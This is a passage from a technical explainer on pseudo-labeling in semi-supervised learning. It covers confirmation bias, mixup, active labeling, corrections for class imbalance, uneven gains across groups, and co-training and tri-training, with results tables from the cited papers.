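To separate the effects, Arazo and colleagues compared four versions on 5,000 held-out images. The "naive" version already had soft labels and both extra terms.

| Validation error (%) | CIFAR-10, 500 labels | CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | CIFAR-100, 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
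| Naive pseudo-labeling | 52.44 | 11.40 | 48.54 |
| At least 16 true labels per batch | 35.08 | 10.90 | 46.60 |
| Mixup | 32.10 | 7.16 | 41.80 |
| Both | 13.68 | 6.90 | 38.78 |

With 500 labels, neither remedy was enough alone. Mixup removed 39% of the errors by itself and 61% when each batch also included 16 true labels. With 4,000 labels on CIFAR-10, results varied by only 4.5 points, and mixup accounted for nearly all of the difference.

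With 4,000 labels, requiring at least eight human-labeled images per batch barely changed the error (7.18% against 7.16%), as one would expect, since a random batch already contains about nine. A minimum of 64 raised the error to 8.20% with 4,000 labels and to 19.40% with 500, perhaps because it left little room for unlabeled images.

Radhakrishnan, Davis and colleagues confirm in *Design Choices for Enhancing Noisy Student Self-Training* that setting a minimum share of true labels in each batch matters little when labels are plentiful. In three tasks with 1,000 to 10,000 labels, reserving 20% or 40% of each batch for true labels raised accuracy by only 0.04 to 0.16 points.

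A network trained on the 500 labeled images alone had a test error of 43.64%. Naive pseudo-labeling had an error of 52.44%, so it appears to do worse than ignoring the unlabeled data. The comparison is inexact, because the labeled-only network used dropout and extra image alterations, and its figure comes from the test images. With 4,000 labels, naive pseudo-labeling clearly helped, with an error of 11.40% compared with 19.26% for labeled images alone.

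### Certainty in wrong answers

To track the network's growing confidence in its wrong answers, Arazo and colleagues took the $M$ images that it misclassified in each epoch and calculated

$$r = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\log h_c(x_i).$$

Here $h_c(x_i)$ is the predicted probability of class $c$ for image $x_i$, so $r$ is the average cross-entropy between a uniform distribution and the prediction. With ten classes, the cross-entropy is 2.30 for a uniform prediction, 4.15 for one with probability 0.91 on the wrong class and 0.01 on each of the others, and 6.22 for one with 0.991 and 0.001 instead.

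If the network splits nearly all the probability equally between two classes and gives the other eight 0.001 each, $r$ is 5.67, higher than for the answer with 91% confidence. $r$ measures how firmly the network rules classes out, which isn't quite the same as confidence in its top answer. Computing $r$ also requires the true classes, so a designer can do it only on labeled images.

Mixup reduced $r$. With 500 labels, adding a minimum number of true labels to every batch lowered $r$ only slightly more, although it cut the error from 32% to 14%. Certainty in errors is therefore a symptom of confirmation bias but a poor measure of how much the bias has increased the error.

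### Where the method failed

The results above come from a 13-layer network. Arazo and colleagues tried two other designs with 500 labels, and then added dropout and random color changes:

| Validation error (%) | 13-layer network | Wide ResNet | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup and 16 true labels per batch | 13.68 | 29.50 | 13.90 |
| With dropout of 10% | 12.62 | 14.14 | 14.78 |
| With dropout of 30% | 11.94 | 30.56 | 14.78 |
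| With dropout of 10% and color changes | 9.16 | 10.94 | 14.96 |

The Wide ResNet failed to learn its labeled images properly while it fitted wrong pseudo-labels. It was the smallest of the three networks, with 1.5 million parameters against 11 million for ResNet-18, so size doesn't explain the failure. Light dropout and color changes fixed the problem, but heavier dropout didn't, and ResNet-18 got slightly worse with every addition.

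With 250 labels and the full set of remedies, the Wide ResNet and ResNet-18 still had test errors of about 24%, while the 13-layer network reached 9.4%. MixMatch had reached 11.1% with the Wide ResNet.

This sensitivity is awkward in practice because detecting it took 5,000 validation labels, ten times the number used for training.

Training a new network in each round does not always help. Curriculum labeling does this to shed old errors, but Radhakrishnan and colleagues got better results on all three of their tasks by continuing from earlier weights. On CIFAR-100, new networks reached 62.2% accuracy, below their first teacher's 63.9%, while networks that kept their weights reached 65.9%.

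### The importance of the first pseudo-labels

Regularization slows the fitting of wrong labels, so it should matter most while many pseudo-labels are wrong. In *Training from a Better Start Point*, Wen, Pizarro and Williams (2022) tested the effect of timing on points that form two interlocking crescents, with two labeled points per class. They made a second set of pseudo-labels by clustering the points and spreading the human labels within each cluster. They added these to the network's own predictions for five epochs, either at the start of training or a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through. Over 20 runs, the final network was more accurate the earlier they did this.

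This may be partly because the clusters' labels had the largest advantage over the network's own at the start. The network also corrected few of its pseudo-labels after the first 25 of 200 updates, so early errors tended to stay.

Mixup can increase error if it starts too soon. One *CalibrateMix* experiment on CIFAR-100, with four labels per class, blended labeled and pseudo-labeled images in every combination. The error was 87% when blending began immediately, 41.5% when it began after a warm-up of about 100 epochs, and 37.1% without mixup.

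### Choosing which images people label

The first pseudo-labels depend on the seed data, so a designer can improve them by choosing carefully which images to have labeled. This is called active learning. Wen and colleagues pretrained a network without labels, clustered the images by its features, and asked for the labels of images near the cluster centers. They then spread those labels through the clusters to make starting pseudo-labels, which they used for the first 7,000 of about a million updates. On CIFAR-10 with only ten human labels, accuracy was:

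| Accuracy (%) | Ten random images labeled | Ten chosen images labeled |
|---|---|---|
| Network's own pseudo-labels from the start | 58.2 | 76.7 |
| With starting pseudo-labels from the clusters | 68.0 | 83.0 |

Choosing the images helped more than improving the pseudo-labels. The 10-point gain in the first column is uncertain, because each figure is an average of only three runs and the standard deviation with random images was 13 to 16 points. With 40 labels, the full method had no advantage over ordinary FlexMatch, which was already at about 95%.

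Gilhuber, Hvingelby and colleagues (2023), in *How To Overcome Confirmation Bias in Semi-Supervised Image Classification By Active Learning*, used harder pools, which they made by altering a collection of handwritten digits in three ways. In one pool, half of the classes were rare. In another, each class consisted mainly of near-copies of a single variant, with few examples of the others. In the last, 95% of the digits were ambiguous. They started with labels for 20 random images and added more in stages up to 250. They chose the additional images at random, by how uncertain the network's predictions were, or by coverage, which means repeatedly picking the image whose features are farthest from those of any labeled image.

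| Accuracy (%) with 250 labels | Labels only, random | Labels only, coverage | FixMatch, random | FixMatch, uncertain | FixMatch, coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare classes | 68.9 | 79.2 | 69.0 | 90.1 | 90.3 |
| Rare variants within classes | 67.8 | 87.6 | 85.1 | 87.6 | 92.9 |
| Ambiguous digits | 82.3 | 83.8 | 71.3 | 62.1 | 78.2 |

In all three pools, training on 250 well-chosen labels without unlabeled data beat FixMatch with randomly chosen labels. Gilhuber and colleagues used a small network and at most 50 epochs, which may have limited FixMatch's performance. The result is still striking because FixMatch already trains on heavily altered images.

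The pool with rare variants resembles the case of the long-haired cats. FixMatch's accepted pseudo-labels were right more often on this pool than on ordinary digits, but test accuracy stalled because the network kept training on variants it could already classify. One human label can identify an unfamiliar variant, which heavier regularization can't do.

The best images to label depend on the labeling budget. With 50 labels in that pool, FixMatch reached 75.8% with coverage sampling, 79.2% with random choice and 84.8% with the most typical images. Wen and colleagues' success with central images fits this pattern. Requesting labels for uncertain images backfired on the ambiguous digits, where even the human labels were questionable.

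### Recent use

Mixup remains common, but recent work chooses more carefully which images to blend. *CalibrateMix* warns that random pairs often combine two wrong pseudo-labels. It instead pairs each human-labeled image with a pseudo-labeled one, and easy images with hard ones. It measures difficulty by how far the assigned class's score has exceeded the next-highest score over the course of training.

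| Error on CIFAR-100 (%) | 4 labels per class | 25 labels per class | 100 labels per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| FixMatch | 44.45 | 29.88 | 22.88 |
| FixMatch with random mixup | 50.53 | 27.17 | 20.76 |
| FixMatch with CalibrateMix | 44.05 | 28.34 | 22.30 |

Random mixup hurt performance with four labels per class but gave the lowest error with 25 or more. Careful pairing avoided this harm but reduced the gain at 25 or more labels.

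*CATCHFed* (2025), which trains one model across many devices, uses mixup to blend pseudo-labeled examples with each other, though *CalibrateMix* advises against this. *XMix* (2026) replaces suspect labels in a badly mislabeled dataset with pseudo-labels and blends those examples with the trusted ones. *ADAPT* (2025) uses mixup to calibrate malware detectors that self-train as malware changes. One of its variants gives each blend the label of the larger component. This simplification removed the calibration benefit in Thulasidasan and colleagues' image experiments.

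Mixup suits language models less well because averaging two sentences doesn't produce a sentence, so Thulasidasan and colleagues had to blend numerical representations of the words instead. Training on true and pseudo-labels together is easier to apply to language models. *TraPO* (2025) trains a model to reason by rewarding correct final answers. For questions without a known answer, it rewards agreement with the most common answer among the model's own attempts. With true answers for 10% of the questions, it came close to the results of full supervision. *DecomposeRL* (2026), which trains a model to check factual claims, lets the designer set the share of claims that have true labels. *Scaling LLM Reasoning from Minimal Labels* (2026) keeps the human-labeled problems in the final training set alongside the pseudo-labeled solutions that pass a separate check.

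Active labeling is also used with language models. *DE-Venus* (2026) selects the training questions before assigning any pseudo-labels. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) chooses which questions to label with true answers within a fixed budget, and trains on those answers together with pseudo-labels for the rest.

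## Keeping frequent classes from crowding out rare ones

Real datasets usually contain far more of some classes than of others, and self-training tends to widen the gap. Suppose a pool holds 900 items of a frequent class and 100 of a rare one, and the classifier correctly labels 99% of the frequent items but only 50% of the rare ones. It gives the frequent label to 891 frequent items and 50 rare ones, 941 in all, and the rare label to the other 50 rare items and 9 frequent ones, 59 in all. The true ratio is 9 to 1, but the ratio among the pseudo-labels is about 16 to 1, even before any retraining.

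Retraining adds to the problem because a classifier learns how common each class is and relies on this in doubtful cases. If a classifier trained at a 9 to 1 ratio of frequent to rare items gives each class a probability of 50% for an image, one trained at 16 to 1 would give the rare class only 36% on the same evidence. More rare items then receive the frequent label, and the next round starts from a larger imbalance, much as in Davisson and Schwartz's runaway receiver.

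Using the same confidence threshold for every class skews the ratio further, since classifiers tend to be less confident about classes they have seldom seen. If 80% of the frequent labels and 30% of the rare ones pass, 753 frequent and 18 rare labels remain, a ratio of 42 to 1. Per-class thresholds like FlexMatch's can let more of the 59 rare labels through, but they don't correct the 50 rare items labeled as the frequent class.

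In *Distribution Aligning Refinery of Pseudo-label for Imbalanced Semi-supervised Learning*, Kim, Hur and colleagues (2020) measured the effect in MixMatch. They removed images from CIFAR-10 until the largest class was 150 times the size of the smallest. Among MixMatch's pseudo-labels, the ratio was 1,046 to 1. Networks trained with unlabeled data were often less accurate on the rare classes than a network trained on the labeled images alone.

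### Skewed labels from balanced data

Pseudo-labels can be imbalanced even when every class is equally common. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Debiased Learning from Naturally Imbalanced Pseudo-Labels*, ran FixMatch on CIFAR-10 with four labels per class and 5,000 unlabeled images of each class. The network labeled 3,323 of the planes as ships and about 4,090 of the frogs as birds. It assigned 8,836 "ship" labels and 780 "frog" labels, a ratio of about 11 to 1.

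Wang and colleagues attribute much of the skew to similarity between classes. They found the same pattern in CLIP, a model pretrained on images and captions. It assigned more than 3,500 ImageNet pictures to one class, about three times as many as the class contains, and the classes it predicted least often closely resembled others. Raising the confidence threshold could worsen the skew.

Their correction lowers the raw scores of classes that the network predicts often. If $f$ holds the scores for an unlabeled image and $\hat{p}$ is a running average of the network's predicted probabilities, the corrected scores are

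$$\tilde{f} = f - \lambda \log \hat{p},$$

with $\lambda = 0.5$ in their experiments. Suppose the average probability is 0.18 for "ship" and 0.03 for "plane", and the network gives an image 0.6 for "ship" and 0.4 for "plane". The correction multiplies the odds in favor of "plane" by $\sqrt{0.18/0.03}$, or 2.4, which raises its probability to 0.62 and changes the pseudo-label. A matching change to the training loss makes the network give neglected classes a larger margin.

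| Accuracy (%) | FixMatch | With the correction |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 40 labels | 86.1 | 94.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 250 labels | 94.9 | 95.4 |
| CIFAR-10, ratio of 100 in seed data and pool | 67.3 | 79.2 |
| CIFAR-10, ratio of 200 in seed data, balanced pool | 72.1 | 83.5 |
| ImageNet, 0.2% of images labeled | 43.6 | 47.9 |
| ImageNet, CLIP's labels instead of human ones | 55.7 | 68.3 |

The last row is a clear case of confirmation bias. CLIP scored 59.6% without further training. FixMatch started from CLIP's labels and ended up less accurate than they were, while the corrected version ended up almost nine points more accurate. In the first CIFAR-10 setting, the corrected network's pseudo-labels were nearly balanced by the end, with between 4,776 and 5,137 in each class.

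*ULFine* (2025) cites evidence from ordinary supervised training that extensively fine-tuning a pretrained model can harm rare classes, and that changing only a few parameters works better. *LoFT* (2025) applies this lighter fine-tuning to self-training, aiming to get well-calibrated pseudo-labels from the start.

### Admitting more of the rare labels

In *CReST*, Wei, Sohn and colleagues (2021) noticed that networks seldom predict rare classes but are usually right when they do. They trained FixMatch on a version of CIFAR-10 in which the largest class had 100 times as many images as the smallest, with a tenth of the images labeled. The network recognized 98.5% of test images from the largest class and 8.4% from the smallest, but when it predicted the smallest class, it was right 97.7% of the time.

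CReST therefore adds a larger share of the rare pseudo-labels to the labeled set:

1. Train a network with FixMatch and label the pool.
2. For each class, keep a fixed share of the pseudo-labels, choosing the most confident.
3. Add these to the original labeled data, train again, and repeat with a fresh selection.

With $L$ classes ordered from largest to smallest and $N_l$ human labels in class $l$, the share kept is

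$$\mu_l = \left(\frac{N_{L+1-l}}{N_1}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

With an imbalance ratio of 100 and $\alpha = 1/3$, CReST keeps all pseudo-labels for the smallest class and 22% for the largest. In the two-class example, it would keep all 59 rare labels and about 452 frequent ones, reducing the ratio of frequent to rare labels from 16:1 to less than 8:1.

| Recognized test images (%) | Largest class | Smallest class | Average of all ten |
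|---|---|---|---|
| FixMatch | 98.7 | 7.2 | 64.9 |
| CReST | 97.7 | 47.9 | 75.0 |
| CReST+ | 93.8 | 70.8 | 79.6 |

CReST+ also adjusts the pseudo-labels towards a more even class distribution. Repeated rounds of conventional self-training, which adds every pseudo-label, brought no improvement. Rebalancing too strongly eventually hurt performance. With $\alpha = 1$, recognition of the smallest class rose from 55.0% to 71.1% after the tenth round, but seven of the other nine classes declined and the average fell by 3 points.

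Wei and colleagues measured the high precision of rare labels on a test set with equal numbers of every class, and precision can be lower in an imbalanced pool. Given 100 items of each class, the classifier in the two-class example would assign the rare label to 50 rare items and one frequent item, so 98% of its rare labels would be right. In the actual pool, 9 of its 59 rare labels are wrong, so only 85% are right. A designer should check rare labels on a sample from the pool before admitting all of them.

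Balanced test sets also favor any shift towards rare classes. If the two-class classifier came to recognize 95% of frequent items and 80% of rare ones, its average accuracy over the classes would rise from 74.5% to 87.5%, but its accuracy on the pool would fall from 94.1% to 93.5%. Whether that is an improvement depends on the harm done by missing a rare item, which may be great if the rare class is a disease.

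### Matching the expected proportions

Designers who know how common each class is can adjust the pseudo-labels to fit. Berthelot, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *ReMixMatch*, introduced a simple version called distribution alignment, based on an idea they trace to Bridle and colleagues in 1992. If $q$ holds the predicted probabilities for an image, $p$ the expected class proportions and $\tilde{p}$ the average prediction over the last 128 batches, the new label is

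$$\tilde{q} = \text{Normalize}\!\left(q \times \frac{p}{\tilde{p}}\right),$$

where normalizing makes the probabilities add up to 1 again. In the two-class example, $p$ is 0.9 and 0.1. If the average prediction matches the pseudo-label counts, $\tilde{p}$ is 0.941 and 0.059. An image with a probability of 0.45 for the rare class then moves to 0.59.

Berthelot and colleagues take $p$ from the labeled data, so they assume the unlabeled pool has the same proportions. CReST+ starts from the same assumption but raises each proportion to a power that falls from 1 to 0.5 over the rounds. At 0.5, a target of 9 to 1 becomes 3 to 1. *Leveraging Label Proportion Prior for Class-Imbalanced Semi-Supervised Learning* (2026) instead adds a loss term that penalizes batches whose average prediction departs from the proportions. Arazo and colleagues' balance penalty does the same with equal proportions as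 the target.

Wang and colleagues criticize distribution alignment for needing the true class proportions, which their own correction doesn't use. But subtracting $\lambda \log \hat{p}$ from the scores is the same as dividing the probabilities by $\hat{p}^{\lambda}$. At $\lambda = 1$, this would be distribution alignment with equal proportions as the target, and at $\lambda = 0.5$ it is a weaker version of the same adjustment. The correction therefore also penalizes classes that really are common.

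Rescaling each label separately doesn't guarantee that the totals come out right. Kim and colleagues' method, DARP, adjusts all the pseudo-labels together. It looks for new labels $\hat{y}_m$ that stay as close as possible to the original ones, $y_m$, while the total for each class $k$ equals its expected number $M_k$:

$$\min_{\hat{y}} \sum_m w_m\, D_{\text{KL}}(\hat{y}_m \,\|\, y_m) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_m \hat{y}_m(k) = M_k \text{ for every } k$$

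$D_{\text{KL}}$ measures the difference between two distributions. The weight $w_m$ is 1 divided by the entropy of the original label, so confident labels change least. Before solving this problem, DARP sets the probability of class $k$ to zero for all but the $2M_k$ images most likely to belong to it. When the seed data and the pool both had a ratio of 150, DARP raised FixMatch's average accuracy over the classes from 68.4% to 70.4%.

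DARP's protection of confident labels is also a weakness, because it protects confident mistakes too. If the network confidently labels every long-haired cat as a dog, DARP will make up any shortage of cats from images with less confident labels.

### When nobody knows the true proportions

The main objection to all these methods is that a wrong target creates errors. Forcing equal proportions on the two-class pool would require 500 rare labels, at least 400 of them wrong. Taking the target from the seed data can be just as harmful. Kim and colleagues found this when they kept a ratio of 100 in the labeled images but changed the pool, in one test reversing it so that its most common class was the rarest in the seed data.

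| Average accuracy over the classes (%) | Balanced pool | Reversed pool |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled images only | 58.8 | 58.8 |
| FixMatch, no alignment | 68.9 | 65.5 |
| ReMixMatch, aligned to the seed data's proportions | 48.3 | 49.0 |
| ReMixMatch, aligned to estimated proportions | 85.0 | 75.3 |
| ReMixMatch with DARP, estimated proportions | 89.7 | 80.1 |

Aligning to the wrong class proportions did about 10 points worse than ignoring the unlabeled data. With estimated proportions, the same method did far better than FixMatch.

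Kim and colleagues estimate the true class counts from the classifier's error rates on labeled examples kept out of training. In the two-class example, if $a$ and $b$ are the unknown numbers of frequent and rare items, the number of frequent pseudo-labels should be $0.99a + 0.5b$. Setting this equal to 941, with $a + b = 1{,}000$, correctly gives 900 frequent and 100 rare items. But error rates are hard to measure for rare classes because few labeled examples are available. Kim and colleagues set aside ten labeled images per class, and their smallest class had only 15. If the classifier happened to recognize six of ten held-out rare items instead of five, the estimate would be 83 rare items, and with four it would be 126.

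The main alternative is expectation-maximization. It starts from assumed class proportions, adjusts every prediction to fit them, averages the adjusted predictions to get new proportions, and repeats. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) reports a method that consistently beat expectation-maximization on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. All these estimates assume that items in each class look the same in the seed data and the pool. A change of style or unknown classes would break that assumption.

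Pham, Herrmann and Zabih (2025), in *Improving realistic semi-supervised learning with doubly robust estimation*, estimate the proportions in a separate first stage and hold them fixed while training the final network. Their estimate for class $c$ over all $N$ examples, labeled and unlabeled, is

$$\frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{\text{all}} P(c \mid x_i) + \sum_{\text{labeled}} \frac{\mathbb{1}[y_i = c] - P(c \mid x_i)}{\pi(y_i)}\right].$$

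The first sum adds up the network's predictions. The second corrects them using the errors on the labeled examples, each divided by $\pi(y_i)$, the chance that an example of that class has a human label. The estimate is called "doubly robust" because it is unbiased if either the predictions or the labeling rates are right.

Pham and colleagues measured an estimate's error as the share of the pool it puts in the wrong class. For example, if 100 of 1,000 items are rare and the estimate is 83, the error is 0.017. They compared their estimate with the one from SimPro, a 2024 method that estimates the proportions from its pseudo-labels during training. On CIFAR-10 with a ratio of 150 in both seed data and pool, their estimate had an error of 0.017, compared with 0.071 for SimPro's, and using it raised SimPro's accuracy from 74.4% to 77.8%. Most other gains were smaller. On CIFAR-100, where the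 rarest classes had only a few labels, the errors were between 0.11 and 0.34 and accuracy hardly changed.

Most experiments use an unlabeled pool whose class proportions match the seed data, are balanced, or reverse the order of the classes. *A Square Peg in a Square Hole* (2025) defines these three cases. *Keep It on a Leash* (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2025) adds pools with arbitrary proportions, and its method, CPG, does not estimate them. CPG moves a pseudo-labeled image into the labeled set only if the network confidently predicts the same class for a lightly altered copy and a heavily altered one. It then corrects the network for the class counts of the enlarged set, which are known, though some of the labels may be wrong.

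CPG averaged 76.4% accuracy over nine CIFAR-10 settings. SimPro averaged 61.7%, less than the 64.9% for FreeMatch, which has no special treatment for imbalance. Pham and colleagues report much better results for SimPro. With an imbalance ratio of 100 in both the labeled and unlabeled sets, they give its accuracy as 79.7%, while Hou and colleagues give 64.1%. The two papers' figures for FixMatch differ by less than a point, so differences in the data can't explain much of the gap. The two groups probably implemented and trained SimPro differently, which makes the published rankings of these methods unreliable.

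The hand-labeled random sample used to estimate how many outsiders a pool contains also gives its rough class proportions. A sample of 200 is too small to measure classes that make up 1% of the pool, but it is large enough to show whether the seed data's proportions are badly wrong.

### Groups that gain least

Class totals can be correct even when the network does worse on some kinds of examples than on others. If it labels 200 long-haired cats as dogs and 200 small dogs as cats, the totals are still right, so none of these methods would correct the errors.

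Zhu, Luo and Liu (2021), in *The Rich Get Richer*, studied how the gains from unlabeled data differ between groups. They defined a group's benefit ratio as

$$\text{BR} = \frac{a_{\text{semi}} - a_{\text{baseline}}}{a_{\text{ideal}} - a_{\text{baseline}}},$$

where the three accuracies come from training with unlabeled data, on the labeled data alone, and with true labels for everything. If these are 80%, 60% and 90%, the group has received two-thirds of the possible benefit. A negative ratio means that unlabeled data made the group's results worse.

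Groups that started with higher accuracy generally had higher ratios, in both image and text classification, even when all groups were the same size. In one experiment, networks learned 20 broad categories of CIFAR-100 images, each made up of five narrower ones, and some of the narrower groups had negative ratios. Zhu and colleagues explain the pattern with a bound on a group's error. The bound grows with the share of wrong pseudo-labels in the group and shrinks as the number of examples increases, so a group does worse when the harm from wrong labels outweighs the benefit of extra examples.

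They also tested classifiers that detect toxic comments, dividing the comments into eight groups by the race mentioned and whether the comment was toxic. With 400 labels and no balancing, three groups had negative ratios, the lowest being −14% for non-toxic comments mentioning Latin people. Balancing the labeled and unlabeled data across groups left one negative ratio, −7% for non-toxic comments mentioning white people. With 800 labels and balanced data, every ratio was positive, between 4% and 25%. The average ratio rose only from 12% to 15%, so the main effect was to spread the benefit more evenly.

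Balancing the unlabeled comments required knowing each comment's group, and designers often don't have that information for unlabeled data. Comparing each group's accuracy before and after self-training is more practical because it needs group information only for a labeled test set.

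## Letting a different model assign the labels

If a model confidently mislabels every image of some kind, the mistake can get through a confidence threshold, repeated noisy passes and a correction of the class totals, because all three rely on the same model's answers. A different model might label those images correctly. Co-training and reranking had already improved taggers and parsers by using a second model. A second model can help less when it makes many of the same errors as the first.

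### How often two models share an error

Suppose two classifiers sort 10,000 photographs into cats and dogs, and each gets 10% wrong. If their errors are independent, each classifier also mislabels 10% of the other's 1,000 errors, so they share 100. If the errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the share of photographs that both get wrong is

$$e^2 + \rho\,e(1-e),$$

where $e$ is the error rate of each classifier.

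| Correlation | Both wrong | One wrong | Both right | Wrong among agreed labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1,800 | 8,100 | 1.2% |
| 0.2 | 280 | 1,440 | 8,280 | 3.3% |
| 0.5 | 550 | 900 | 8,550 | 6.0% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0 | 9,000 | 10.0% |

Keeping only the labels both classifiers agree on cuts the error from 10% to 1.2% if their errors are independent, but only to 6.0% if the correlation is 0.5. Frequent agreement can therefore be a bad sign, because it may mean that the classifiers make the same errors. In the last row, they agree on every label, so the second one doesn't reduce the error.

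When two classifiers disagree on a two-class problem, exactly one of them is wrong. If their error rates are $e_1$ and $e_2$ and they disagree on a share $d$ of the pool, both are wrong on $(e_1+e_2-d)/2$ of it. The designer can measure $d$ without labels and estimate $e_1$ and $e_2$ from a human-labeled sample. With more than two classes, the formula overstates how often both give the same wrong answer, because they can also give different wrong answers.

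In *Theoretical Foundation of Co-Training and Disagreement-Based Algorithms*, Wang and Zhou (2017) worked out how much disagreement guarantees that two classifiers improve by labeling for each other. For a guaranteed gain in the first round, classifiers with error rates $e_1$ and $e_2$ must initially disagree on more than $e_1+e_2/2$ and more than $e_2+e_1/2$ of the inputs. If both error rates are 10%, the threshold is 15%, which only the first row of the table reaches. A pair that disagrees less may still improve, but isn't guaranteed to.

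### Co-training with two views

The most thorough way to separate two classifiers is to give them different information. Blum and Mitchell (1998), in *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, divided the description of each example into two "views". For a web page, one view was the words on the page and the other was the words in links pointing to it. Their theory makes two assumptions:

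- Either view alone is enough to classify every example correctly.
- Within each class, the views are independent. Once you know that a page is a course home page, its text tells you nothing more about the wording of the links to it.

Errors that are systematic in one kind of input can be scattered in another that is independent of it. In the pool of 5,000 cats and 5,000 dogs, the teacher labels all 2,000 long-haired cats "dog", and a second photograph classifier trained on those labels would learn the same mistake. Suppose, though, that each photograph comes with a recording of the animal, and that long-haired cats sound like other cats. A classifier trained only on the recordings then gets 5,000 similar meows, 3,000 labeled "cat" and 2,000 labeled "dog". Its best fit is to give each meow a 60% probability of "cat", so it labels all the cats correctly. Its labels can then be used to train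 the photograph classifier to recognize long-haired cats.

Blum and Mitchell proved that even a poor classifier is a sufficient start under these assumptions. Suppose a share $p$ of pages belongs to the class, and a rule in one view marks a share $c$ of all pages, of which a share $q$ really belongs. The rule then misses a share $\alpha$ of the class and wrongly marks a share $\beta$ of the other pages:

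$$\alpha = 1-\frac{qc}{p}, \qquad \beta = \frac{(1-q)c}{1-p}$$

In the other view these errors look random. A learning method that tolerates random label errors can learn the class to any desired accuracy as long as $\alpha+\beta<1$, which holds whenever $q$ is greater than $p$. For example, suppose 22% of pages are course home pages, and the word "handouts" appears on a tenth of all pages, half of which are course pages. Labeling every page with that word as a course page marks 23% of the course pages and 6% of the others. Most course pages get the wrong label, but links typical of course pages still lead to marked pages more than three times as often as other links.

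Blum and Mitchell saw this result as a reason to doubt the independence assumption, since few real problems are that easy. According to Wang and Zhou, later theorists replaced independence with an expansion condition, but also assumed that neither classifier is ever "confident but wrong". This second assumption rules out confirmation bias.

The experiment used 1,051 pages from four university computer science departments. Blum and Mitchell trained one simple classifier per view on 12 labeled pages. In each of 30 rounds, each classifier labeled four pages from a small random pool, choosing the one it rated most likely to be a course page and the three it rated least likely. Both classifiers then trained on all the new labels.

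| Error rate (%) | Words on the page | Words in links | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 labeled pages only | 12.9 | 12.4 | 11.1 |
| After co-training | 6.2 | 11.6 | 5.0 |

A classifier that never predicted a course page would have an error of 22%. The gain is large, but Blum and Mitchell did not run ordinary self-training for comparison, so the experiment doesn't show how much of it came from having two views. The links helped the page classifier far more than the pages helped the link classifier, perhaps because links contain few words.

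Blum and Mitchell also interpret Yarowsky's method as a kind of co-training. The words around "plant" are one view and the document it appears in is the other, because a word usually keeps one sense throughout a document.

### When the features have no natural split

Many tasks don't have two views. *Weakly Supervised Natural Language Learning Without Redundant Views* (Ng and Cardie, 2003) studied one such task, deciding whether two noun phrases in a text refer to the same thing. The classifier used 25 features, such as whether the phrases agree in number and how far apart they are. For co-training, Ng and Cardie tried three ways of dividing these features into two views, including a random split.

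They compared this with self-training by a committee. Each member trained on a random resample of the labeled examples and used all 25 features. An unlabeled example entered the training set only if every member gave it the same label. Both methods started from a single annotated text and used 29 unlabeled ones, in each of two collections:

| f-score | MUC-6 | MUC-7 |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled text only | 55.5 | 43.8 |
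| Co-training | 60.1 | 53.3 |
| Committee self-training | 64.1 | 58.3 |

The figures are the best test scores over all the settings that Ng and Cardie tried, so they overstate how well both methods perform. Co-training scored lower even though it was tried with many more settings. Co-training was also hard to stop at the right time. In one run, its score peaked after 220 rounds and fell below the starting score after 570.

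Splitting the features made each classifier weaker. On MUC-6, co-training found only 47.5% of the true links between phrases, compared with 54.1% for the committee, which Ng and Cardie took as a sign that neither view was sufficient. But their result doesn't favor a single model checking its own labels, because the committee's members were trained on different samples. The committee's vote had already raised the MUC-6 score to 58.5 before any unlabeled text was used.

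Tri-training uses the same source of variety. Zhou and Li (2005), in *Tri-training*, proposed it as a form of co-training that needs no separate views:

1. Draw three random resamples of the seed data and train a classifier on each.
2. When two classifiers agree on an unlabeled example, give that label to the third as a pseudo-label.
3. Retrain, and repeat until the classifiers stop changing.
4. Classify new examples by majority vote.

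Since two classifiers can agree on a wrong label, the program accepts a new batch only if its size makes up for its errors. Zhang Yong and colleagues (2021), in *基于交叉熵的安全Tri-training算法* ("A Safe Tri-training Algorithm Based on Cross-Entropy"), give the condition, which in simpler notation is

$$n_t\left(1-\frac{2w_t}{n_t}\right)^2 > n_{t-1}\left(1-\frac{2w_{t-1}}{n_{t-1}}\right)^2.$$

Here $n_t$ is the total number of human labels and pseudo-labels in round $t$, and $w_t$ is the expected number of wrong ones. Suppose there are 100 correct human labels and the last round added 500 pseudo-labels, 10% of them wrong. The right-hand side is 417. A new set of 1,000 pseudo-labels scores 582 if 15% are wrong and 327 if 25% are wrong, so the program accepts it in the first case and rejects it in the second.

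The weak point is estimating $w_t$, because measuring how often a pair agrees on a wrong answer requires labeled examples. If the classifiers have trained on those examples, the estimate will be too low. Resampling also can't add anything the seed data lack. If the seed data contain no long-haired cats, neither do the three samples, and all three classifiers may label such cats as dogs.

### Networks that grow alike

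Two models that start out different may become more alike as they train on each other's labels. Wang and Zhou proved that when one classifier trains on another's labels, the expected disagreement between them cannot rise. As this disagreement approaches zero, co-training turns into self-training. This may be why Steedman and colleagues' co-trained parser eventually stopped improving.

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Where is the Bottleneck of Adversarial Learning with Unlabeled Data?*, observed the process in deep networks. They trained two networks to agree on unlabeled images, and fed them the labeled images in different orders to keep them different. Their predictions differed widely during the first 50 epochs but were nearly identical after 350. Co-training at first gave more accurate pseudo-labels than self-training. With 20,000 to 30,000 unlabeled images, the two methods' pseudo-labels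 were about equally accurate, because the co-trained networks no longer corrected each other. To stop the networks from becoming alike, Zhang and colleagues trained each one on images altered to fool the other.

A different remedy comes from research on human labels that contain mistakes. In Co-teaching, each of two networks selects the examples with the lowest loss, which are the most likely to have correct labels, and passes them to the other for training. Yu, Han and colleagues (2019), in *How does Disagreement Help Generalization against Label Corruption?*, found that these networks also converge toward each other. Selecting only from examples on which the networks disagree kept the networks different and improved accuracy. Training on disagreements without the low-loss selection did not work, since disagreement doesn't show which network is right. *Agreement or Disagreement in Noise-tolerant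 Mutual Learning?* (2022) adds that training only on disagreements is slower and less stable.

### An average of the student's past

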